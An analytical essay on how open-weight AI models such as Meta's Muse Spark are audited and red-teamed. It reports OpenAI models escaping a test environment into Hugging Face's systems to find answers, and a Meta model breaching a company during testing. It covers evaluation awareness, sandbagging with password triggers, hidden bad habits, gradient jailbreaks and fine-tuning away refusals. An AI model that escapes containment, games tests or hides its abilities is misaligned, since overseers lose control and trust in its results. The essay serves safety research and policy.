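Meta launched two more closed versions before it opened anything in the Muse Spark line. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June, covers a variant that did slightly better on some biology tests and slightly worse on another. Meta again rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower, partly because it had carried over safeguards from Muse Spark and because people would use the variant within Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, describes improvements in various fields.

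Muse Spark 1.2, the version Meta later opened, is unlikely to contain much less knowledge of biology than its predecessors, so it probably also started at the high level. If so, Meta could justify publishing it only with safeguards that would work on other people's computers.

This helps explain why Meta gave the open version extra safety training. Meta tested that version under a framework with another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and announced in October that the model had met the thresholds for release. The announcement contains no safety scores. Meta referred readers to the model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

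Meta didn't say in the announcement whether it had tested modified versions of the model. If the new framework kept the April rules on open weights, Meta should have tried both to train out the model's refusals and to make it better at dangerous work. OpenAI did comparable tests before it released gpt-oss-120b and published its conclusion. Meta's omission is more noticeable because it also used the announcement to recommend a tool for fine-tuning the model.

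"Met the thresholds" could describe either of two situations. Muse Spark Open might stay below the high level even after someone fine-tunes it for harm, in which case the safety training is a useful extra. Or it might reach that level once its refusals are removed, which would be much less reassuring because the decision to release it would then depend entirely on how hard they are to remove.

Meta's summary, which says the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured", doesn't help much either. In April, Meta used almost the same words about the closed Muse Spark. The Muse Spark report then described a model that was high risk without safeguards and that a persistent attacker succeeded against 44.6% of the time. The April summary wasn't false, since Meta AI did refuse nearly all the most dangerous requests, but a reader who had only the summary would have missed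 both findings.

The timing of the report is also a problem. The report on the closed Muse Spark is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, but Meta could still act on an expert's criticism then because the model was closed. A report published after the release is much less useful for Muse Spark Open, because Meta can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. The April framework calls for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and a prompt update when a closed model becomes an open one, but it doesn't require Meta to publish before it releases the weights.

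### What the outside testers did

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and oversee them, tested the closed model Muse Spark shortly before its launch. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the behaviours it looked for, including sabotage, covert actions, attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere and deliberate underperformance on tests. Apollo's main published finding was that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model often recognised a situation as a test of its behaviour and reasoned that it should therefore be honest.

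This makes the other results harder to trust, because a model that behaves well when it notices a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Meta found that Muse Spark's outputs mentioned a suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones, probably because the model had seen public material before. This awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, according to Meta, and none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make all its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

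Apollo found something important, and Meta published the finding and followed it up. Meta still launched the model, as it was entitled to do. An outside tester that withholds its opinion doesn't stop a release either. In February, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

An outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, found a handful of working jailbreaks in Muse Spark. Meta fixed most of them before the launch, but it made the fixes in Meta AI, so they may not carry over to a downloaded copy of the model. The security company Gray Swan also tested how easily hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack the model, and found Muse Spark more vulnerable than the other models it evaluated.

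Meta itself ran some tests that sound external. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes PropensityBench, which university researchers helped develop to test how models behave under pressure. Meta's own scientists ran it on Muse Spark. A good public test makes it easier for others to repeat the work later, but Meta still chose how to run this one and what to report.

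Outside testing can also go wrong. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during a test run with the contractor Irregular. Testers need to give a model realistic targets and tools to find out whether it can hack, and if they don't seal the test off properly, the model can attack someone who never agreed to take part. The breach doesn't by itself show that Meta's cyber rating was wrong, because the company may have been poorly defended, but it does provide evidence that a benchmark can't. Meta promises in its framework to update a model's safety report after a major incident, and its handling of the breach is a fair test of that promise.

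In the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg proposed that leading labs share intermediate checkpoints and technical staff with the government instead of waiting until training is complete. Officials could then start repairing critical systems before a new model came out. But a checkpoint can lack abilities that the model gains later, and it won't yet have the final safety training, so an examiner would also need to see the finished weights.

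### Could the independent directors act as auditors?

In the same essay, Zuckerberg also promised that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it would not be in his, Meta's or the world's interest for him to be the "sole decision-maker" on how the company deploys superintelligence.

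The directors' power over the criteria could be significant. When Meta changed the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", the framework needed confirmation only from the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Under the new arrangement, executives would have to persuade people outside management. Directors could, for example, insist that Meta fine-tune each model for harm and publish the results before making it downloadable.

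The board's power over individual releases is less clear. Zuckerberg wrote of "reviewing whether each model release adheres to the criteria", which could mean that the directors must approve a release beforehand or that they read about it at the next quarterly meeting. Either might be enough for a closed model, but a review after an open release could only improve the next decision. He also didn't say whether the directors would have their own technical experts. Without them, the board would depend on summaries from the people whose work it was supposed to check.

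Unlike an outside testing group such as Apollo, directors can demand internal documents and question staff about, for example, a skipped test. They also have legal duties to the company and its shareholders. But a board is part of the company it oversees, so even strict board oversight is internal and not an audit. The closest Meta has come to an audit is the outside testing of the closed Muse Spark, which covered some risks and left the decision with Meta. The White House accord that Meta signed in September goes further by including a voluntary promise of external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

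The larger difficulty is that Zuckerberg's shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, which gives him a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and lets him decide who sits on the board. A director may be independent in the usual sense, with no job at Meta and no business with it, but still owe the seat to him. If the directors blocked a model he wanted to release, he could replace them.

Zuckerberg responds in his essay that although Meta is founder-controlled, the chief executives of all the leading labs have extensive authority over releases. He encourages the other labs to adopt similar structures and suggests that an industry-wide version would help. The comparison is fair, and a board with a formal role is better than none, but this doesn't make Meta's directors any more independent of him. An industry-wide body might be more independent if he couldn't choose its members. For now, the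 main protection is that a public company can't dismiss its directors quietly. If Zuckerberg removed them over a safety dispute, investors and regulators would find out within days, so he might choose to accept a delay to the model instead.

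## What can outsiders examine once the weights are public?

Meta released Muse Spark Open without announcing its safety scores, but outsiders can now measure some of them. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model, ask it dangerous questions and count the refusals. They can also fine-tune it and check whether it still refuses, a test Meta hasn't said it ran.

Supporters of open models regard this as a form of oversight, and they can make a good case that it is stricter than an audit. A closed developer chooses its examiners, decides what they may see and often has a say in what they publish. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these powers. Critics, competitors and foreign governments can then study the model for years without asking permission. If one of them exaggerates a finding, the others can check it on an identical copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more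 vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, told policymakers in a July 2026 letter that open models "increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated".

Most outside evaluators of closed models have had only black-box access, so a graduate student who downloads an open-weight model could examine it more deeply than a professional auditor could examine a closed one.

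### What the weights add to an examination

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why this depth of access matters. An examiner who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that a fault is absent, because nobody can try every possible input.

The weights make the search for faults much more efficient. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether any string of text will make a model explain how to build a bomb. Without the weights, they try different phrasings and keep the ones that seem to get closer, but if they have the weights, they can calculate gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the probability of the forbidden answer. They make the most promising change, recalculate and repeat. The resulting prompts often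 look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Some also work on other models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models first.

An examiner with the weights can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An examiner without the weights can compare its answers to liberals and conservatives, but a thousand even-handed conversations don't rule out a biased one. Someone with the weights can record the model's internal numbers during conversations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe fails, the model probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on. This is stronger evidence than the thousand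 conversations, though not proof, since a better probe might succeed.

Outsiders can also run the kind of fine-tuning test that Meta's framework calls for, which may restore dangerous abilities that the developer tried to train out. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test on the same weights, whereas the host of a closed model may have changed the model by then.

| What an examiner may want to do | Hosted model | Open weights | Open weights, code and data |
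|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and score the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the internal states | If the developer arranges it | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | If the host offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test years later | If the host keeps that version | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | If the developer arranges it | No | Yes |
| See what people use the model for | If the host shares its records | Only where a host keeps records | Only where a host keeps records |

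Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which a developer can give without publishing the weights. It could let auditors run their own code on the weights without being able to copy them, or invite them to work at a secure site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. A closed developer could arrange such an audit before release, when the findings would be most useful. But Casper and colleagues also expect developers to restrict access unless the law stops them, so most researchers will be able to examine only published weights.

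### Does looking inside a model work?

Research since 2024 has given a mixed answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it has advantages. One is that testing a model's outputs measures how it behaves in practice, while an examiner who reads its internal states still has to work out what they mean for its behaviour.

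In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with known faults. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, trained to have one of 14 bad habits, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and finished with ten guesses about its habit. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool, and counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

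With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many different texts and collected the target model's continuations. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their habit by reading documents about it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that read or altered internal states helped with only some models. One that altered them to push the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

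So an examiner doesn't necessarily learn more by examining a model's internals. But the agent doing the investigating often failed to make use of tools that had turned up relevant evidence, so a skilled person might do better with them. The tool that performed best also depends on access that open weights guarantee, because it needs the model to continue raw text outside the usual chat format. A company that hosts a model can decline to offer this, but anyone with the weights can do it.

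Fine-tuning looks more promising. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, added to confuse the examiners. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by asking questions and using probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

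This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to certify a model as honest. However, Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored an underperforming model's full ability. An examiner who wants to know how dangerous a model could be therefore doesn't have to decide whether it was holding back, as long as they can make it stop. This is relevant to Muse Spark Open because Apollo found that the original Muse Spark often recognised tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that learned to hide its abilities in some other way.

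The two underperformers were also altered copies of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. The two papers appeared 12 and 14 months later. Both teams could publish their altered models for others to study because Meta had released the original weights, though neither team was looking for faults in Llama itself.

### A government test of Kimi K3

Governments have been quicker. The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on the website of NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes two main tests.

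In the first test, the examiners gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and asked it to develop attacks that used them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June, scored 24.4%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

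The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The examiners concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

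This examination was fast and informative, but it didn't require public weights. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the results came out. The examiners say Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability rests on the browser test alone. Once they had the weights, they could run the other tests on their own machines. The timing was unusually good because anyone worried by the results still had a few days to prepare, though neither examining body could make Moonshot delay the release.

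CAISI has also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and published the evaluation more than a month after the model's release. NIST reports that the model censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. An outsider who tested it only in English could easily have missed the heavy censorship in Chinese.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

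In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers. Hugging Face then wanted AI models to help it work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It finished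 the analysis in hours, and says such work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face's experience is a good practical argument for open weights. The company needed help urgently and didn't have to persuade another company that it was the victim. A closed developer could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted version. Those teams would still have to send the developer their sensitive data unless it installed the model on their machines. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready to run before they are attacked. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

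Hugging Face was using an open model to investigate an attack, which is different from examining the open model itself. The incident also shows a kind of oversight that works only when a developer hosts its models. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI employees saw signs in their own systems over the following weekend, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) says it then worked with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. If someone had run the attack with a downloaded model, its developer would have had no records to search. However, OpenAI's records didn't prevent the attack, and the company seems to have understood them only after Hugging Face announced it.

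### Who looks, and what they can't see

People who download a model can study it in detail but can't see what others are doing with it. According to CBS News, Anthropic, which monitors the use of Claude, discovered people using it "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and reported them. Studying Claude's weights would not have revealed this use.

The training data is usually missing too. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers with access to widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. Access to the data also helps an examiner check whether someone planted text to give the model a hidden weakness. With only the weights, the examiner has to find that weakness through its effects, which is hard because no one can read weights like source code. The best tool in *AuditBench* failed 42%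 of the time, even though its user knew that every model had a planted fault and could make ten guesses.

Cost rules out many potential examiners. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, just loading the model would take the memory of six of the largest Mac Studios. Fully fine-tuning it would take several times as much, because the training software has to store extra numbers for each weight. Examiners can avoid much of that extra memory use by training a small set of additional weights instead, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but they still have to run the full model. The Llama model in their experiments is a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3, and nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to the biggest models. Governments and large companies can afford to repeat such work on those models, but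 most university departments can't.

Even people who are able to examine a model have no duty to do so. Taylor's examiners spent 240 person-hours on five models and misjudged most of them, and few people will volunteer that much time for a model that doesn't interest them. Attention also varies greatly between models. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as gpt-oss had at the same age. If nobody reports a flaw in a less popular model, several experts may have looked and found nothing, or no expert may have looked. With an auditor's report, readers at least know what the auditor tested. Attackers can also examine the weights, and they have good reason to keep their findings secret.

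Some of the most important tests are also unsuitable for volunteers. To find out whether Muse Spark Open could help someone make a biological weapon after fine-tuning, an examiner would need dangerous training examples and the expertise to judge the answers, and it would be better if few people had both. For such tests, public weights can't replace a small group of qualified examiners, who could do the same work before release.

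An examination after release comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, so examiners should have some idea of what to expect. This helps most when the danger comes from a model's general level of ability. It helps little with a fault specific to one model, such as a planted weakness or refusals that are unusually easy to remove.

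### Why a model is harder to repair than software

The companies' letter says that openness allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities, a familiar argument for open-source software. A programmer who notices a faulty line of code can propose a correction, which the program's maintainers check and include in the next version for users to install. Closed software can be fixed in much the same way once someone reports the fault. For example, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which fixed it.

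Outsiders can find a fault in a model, prove it to others and publish the prompt that triggers it, but they usually can't point to the weights that cause it. The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of the correct behaviour, though Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place and may create new ones. Volunteers can publish a repaired copy if the licence allows it, but the developer doesn't have to adopt their changes. Anyone who has already built a specialised version on the faulty weights will probably have to repeat some of their own training to benefit from the repair.

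Whether people install a repaired version depends on who the fault harms. JFrog's customers want the new version of Artifactory because attackers could use the old one against them. Some faults in models also harm the people who use them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models may endanger the companies that build on them and those companies' customers. Someone who lets Muse Spark Open read their email would want a version that is harder to hijack with instructions hidden in a message. For these faults, the comparison with software works, and public examination should make users safer.

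Releasing a repaired version fails when the fault is that the model helps people do harm. Moonshot could publish a version of Kimi K3 that refuses to write attacks on browsers, and honest users might install it or might not notice the difference. But people who use the model to write such attacks would keep the old version, because it still writes them.

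## What changes for an audit when a release cannot be recalled?

When an audit misses a fault in a closed model, the developer can still correct it after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published four months later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

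A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they are not opponents of open release. An auditor with doubts about a model has a reason to recommend waiting, because the developer can still decide later whether to release the weights. Waiting also has a downside for everyone who would have put the model to good use in the meantime.

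### What the auditor can no longer rely on

For an auditor, an open release differs from a hosted one because nobody can withdraw the copies, the weights come without the safeguards around a hosted service, and people run modified versions that the auditor never saw.

Nobody can withdraw the copies of an openly released model, so the auditor can't approve a doubtful case and wait to see what happens. With a hosted model, the auditor may reasonably approve a release on condition that the developer watches for a particular kind of misuse and steps in if it appears, but an open release rules that out. Tse and colleagues add that many products may be built on the same few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can make them all fail in the same way.

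A developer can publish filters alongside the weights to make up for the missing safeguards. Casper and colleagues consider these filters very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would decide what to build around the model. An auditor of an open model therefore has to assess it without knowing what systems it will be used in.

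The modified versions are the hardest to deal with. People can remove the safeguards a developer trained into an open model. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models exist in versions altered for this purpose. Others weaken the safeguards by accident, since even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse. A model may also pass through several companies in different countries before it reaches a user. Any of them could introduce a fault, and it may be hard to establish afterwards which one did.

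Trained-in safeguards are still useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. A distressed teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm is probably using the model more or less as the developer released it, so an auditor should test how that version responds. But the safeguards offer much less protection against someone who is determined to cause harm and can download a copy that someone else has altered.

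For deliberate and serious misuse, the auditor therefore has to judge what the model could do without any safeguards. They also have to allow for later improvements in how people use it. The weights in a downloaded file don't change, but people will develop better search tools, task-management software and training examples for the model, and computing power will probably get cheaper. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training or longer reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. An auditor who examines a model in December 2026 has to consider what people will do with it in 2027 and 2028. Tse and colleagues conclude that open models need a larger margin of safety, so a test result that would be acceptable for a hosted model might be a reason for further precautions before an open release.

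### How much stricter would the audit have to be?

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, auditors examine a closed model and an open one, and miss some flaws that let people misuse them. The closed model's developer fixes each missed flaw after 30 days. The open model stays in use with its flaws for 730 days. Both models have the same number of users, and a flaw does the same amount of harm each day the model is in use.

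If the auditors of the closed model miss 5% of such flaws, the expected exposure is 5% of 30 days, or 1.5 days per flaw. For the open model, where the exposure from a missed flaw is 730 days, auditors can miss only about 0.2% of flaws (1.5/730) to keep the expected exposure equally low.

These assumptions are too simple. Fixes are often partial, people move to newer models, and society gets better at defending itself. The table shows how exposure changes when each assumption changes, measured in days of use at the first day's level.

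| Assumption | Exposure per missed flaw, closed model | Exposure per missed flaw, open model | Share of flaws the open model's auditors can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 days | 730 days | 0.2% |
| The closed developer's fix prevents only 80% of the harm | 170 days | 730 days | 1.2% |
| Use of both models halves every 180 days | 28 days | 244 days | 0.6% |
| Better defences halve the harm after the first year | 30 days | 548 days | 0.3% |
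| Partial fixes, falling use and better defences together | 67 days | 220 days | 1.5% |
| People learn to get more out of the models, and daily harm doubles steadily over two years | 31 days | 1,095 days | 0.1% |

Partial fixes make the most difference, because a closed developer that only partly solves a problem loses much of its advantage. A closed developer that never notices the problem has no advantage. Falling use may help less than the table suggests, since people who depend on a flaw have a reason to keep the old model. Even with all three favourable changes, the open model's auditors must keep the number of flaws they miss below a third of what the closed model's auditors can miss.

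It would also be very difficult to show that an audit was this good. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws, auditors would need to find every one of about 60 flaws planted as a test. To show that they miss fewer than 0.2%, they would need to find every one of about 1,500. Even the best tool in *AuditBench* fell far short of either standard.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by asking whether the release would be acceptable if every safeguard failed. They then don't have to find every weakness in the safeguards, but they do have to estimate the model's full abilities, which they can also get wrong.

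### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer this question before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, access to relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a published one.

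The researchers then acted as attackers, producing a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, without noticeably reducing its general ability, and training further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss's ability in biology with that of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

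One test used long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown that its refusals worked, but almost nothing about the model's knowledge of the subject.

Across the four main biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI also took into account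 how little gpt-oss added to what existing open models could do.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made very little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model remained behind o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Many of their failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself.

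Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage this when searching published code for weaknesses, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. This estimate could become out of date while people are still using the model, because better software for directing the model might reduce the number of attempts needed, and cheaper computing would lower the cost of each one.

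### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers weren't available online. It declined to use a more powerful way of running the model in all the tests because it expected little improvement.

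The review was narrower than an audit. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR initially received transcripts from an altered version of another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and removed a reference to an earlier draft at the company's request. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions.

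In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such experiments, so it asked outsiders to check its method instead of repeating the work. This explanation is reasonable, but if only a large developer can carry out a convincing worst-case test, independent auditors will depend on the developer for the result that matters most. A government body could buy the computing power for a million-dollar test, but it would also need people who can train a model as effectively as OpenAI does.

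METR's main remaining concern was what results would have put gpt-oss at the High level. When METR asked, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore see that the altered model was weaker than o3 on most tests, but not how far o3 was from the High threshold. It may not have been far, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, which it launched in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry.

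Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, and other researchers have had better results with more elaborate ones. Most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous work. They also didn't alter the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those.

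Another limit was that METR, by its own account, wasn't asked to consider anyone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed an attacker would have. A biotechnology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. A criminal could use that version without paying for any of the training. The million-dollar budget is therefore a sensible cap on what one attacker might spend, but it doesn't account for the work other people might put into the model over two years.

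Despite these weaknesses, the study is much better evidence than a table of refusal rates, because the researchers tried to make the model dangerous, reported where they succeeded and explained why they might have missed something. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that in August 2025, a skilled team with a large budget couldn't make gpt-oss clearly more dangerous than o3.

### A comparable test in 2026

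Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A later case is Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines published in 2026 with a smaller version. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what people could get from existing open models.

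Inkling's testing was less demanding than gpt-oss's in one respect. Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals but doesn't describe training them to be better at biology or hacking. Its post also gives no scores, so readers can't check its conclusion.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling itself before its release, which was more direct than METR's review of a method. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether they also tested the altered versions, which would be the most useful for judging an irreversible release.

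In a thorough worst-case test, the developer would try to increase the model's dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did, and outsiders would examine the altered model before the original was released.

### Can developers build safeguards that last?

If a model fails a worst-case test, its developer can keep it closed or try to make it less dangerous in a way that survives further training. One approach is to prevent the model from ever learning dangerous information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

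The researchers first searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which judged whether they were about the forbidden topics. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, but the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

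They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. In each training step, the software adjusts the weights after processing a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models that had received safeguards only after their main training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

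But the filtered models might not resist the attacker that OpenAI had in mind. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker had about 10,000 times as much to spend. Such an attacker would still need the right training material and the expertise to select it, but Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how much of an obstacle this would be.

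When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use it almost as well as an unfiltered model. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine might therefore supply much of the information the developer removed. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

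O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives limited extra help when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without AI. This is true of a single fact, but a complex project also requires knowing what to search for and how the results fit together. Human experts are better at this than novices, and a model with knowledge of the subject may be better at it than one without. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

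It is also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. OpenAI used milder filtering for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which had been trained without this reduction. The remaining text may have been enough for a capable model to learn the subject.

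Filtering also seems to work best against dangers that depend on large areas of specialised knowledge. It doesn't reliably change general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. For hacking, it may remove too much useful material, since programmers need to understand many of the same weaknesses to repair them.

The alternatives have not done better so far. Researchers have tried to make finished models forget dangerous information, a technique called unlearning. They often report that the unlearning withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other people tested them. Methods that last longer tend to make the model worse in general. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, but this often raised their filtered models' scores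 on questions about biological threats.

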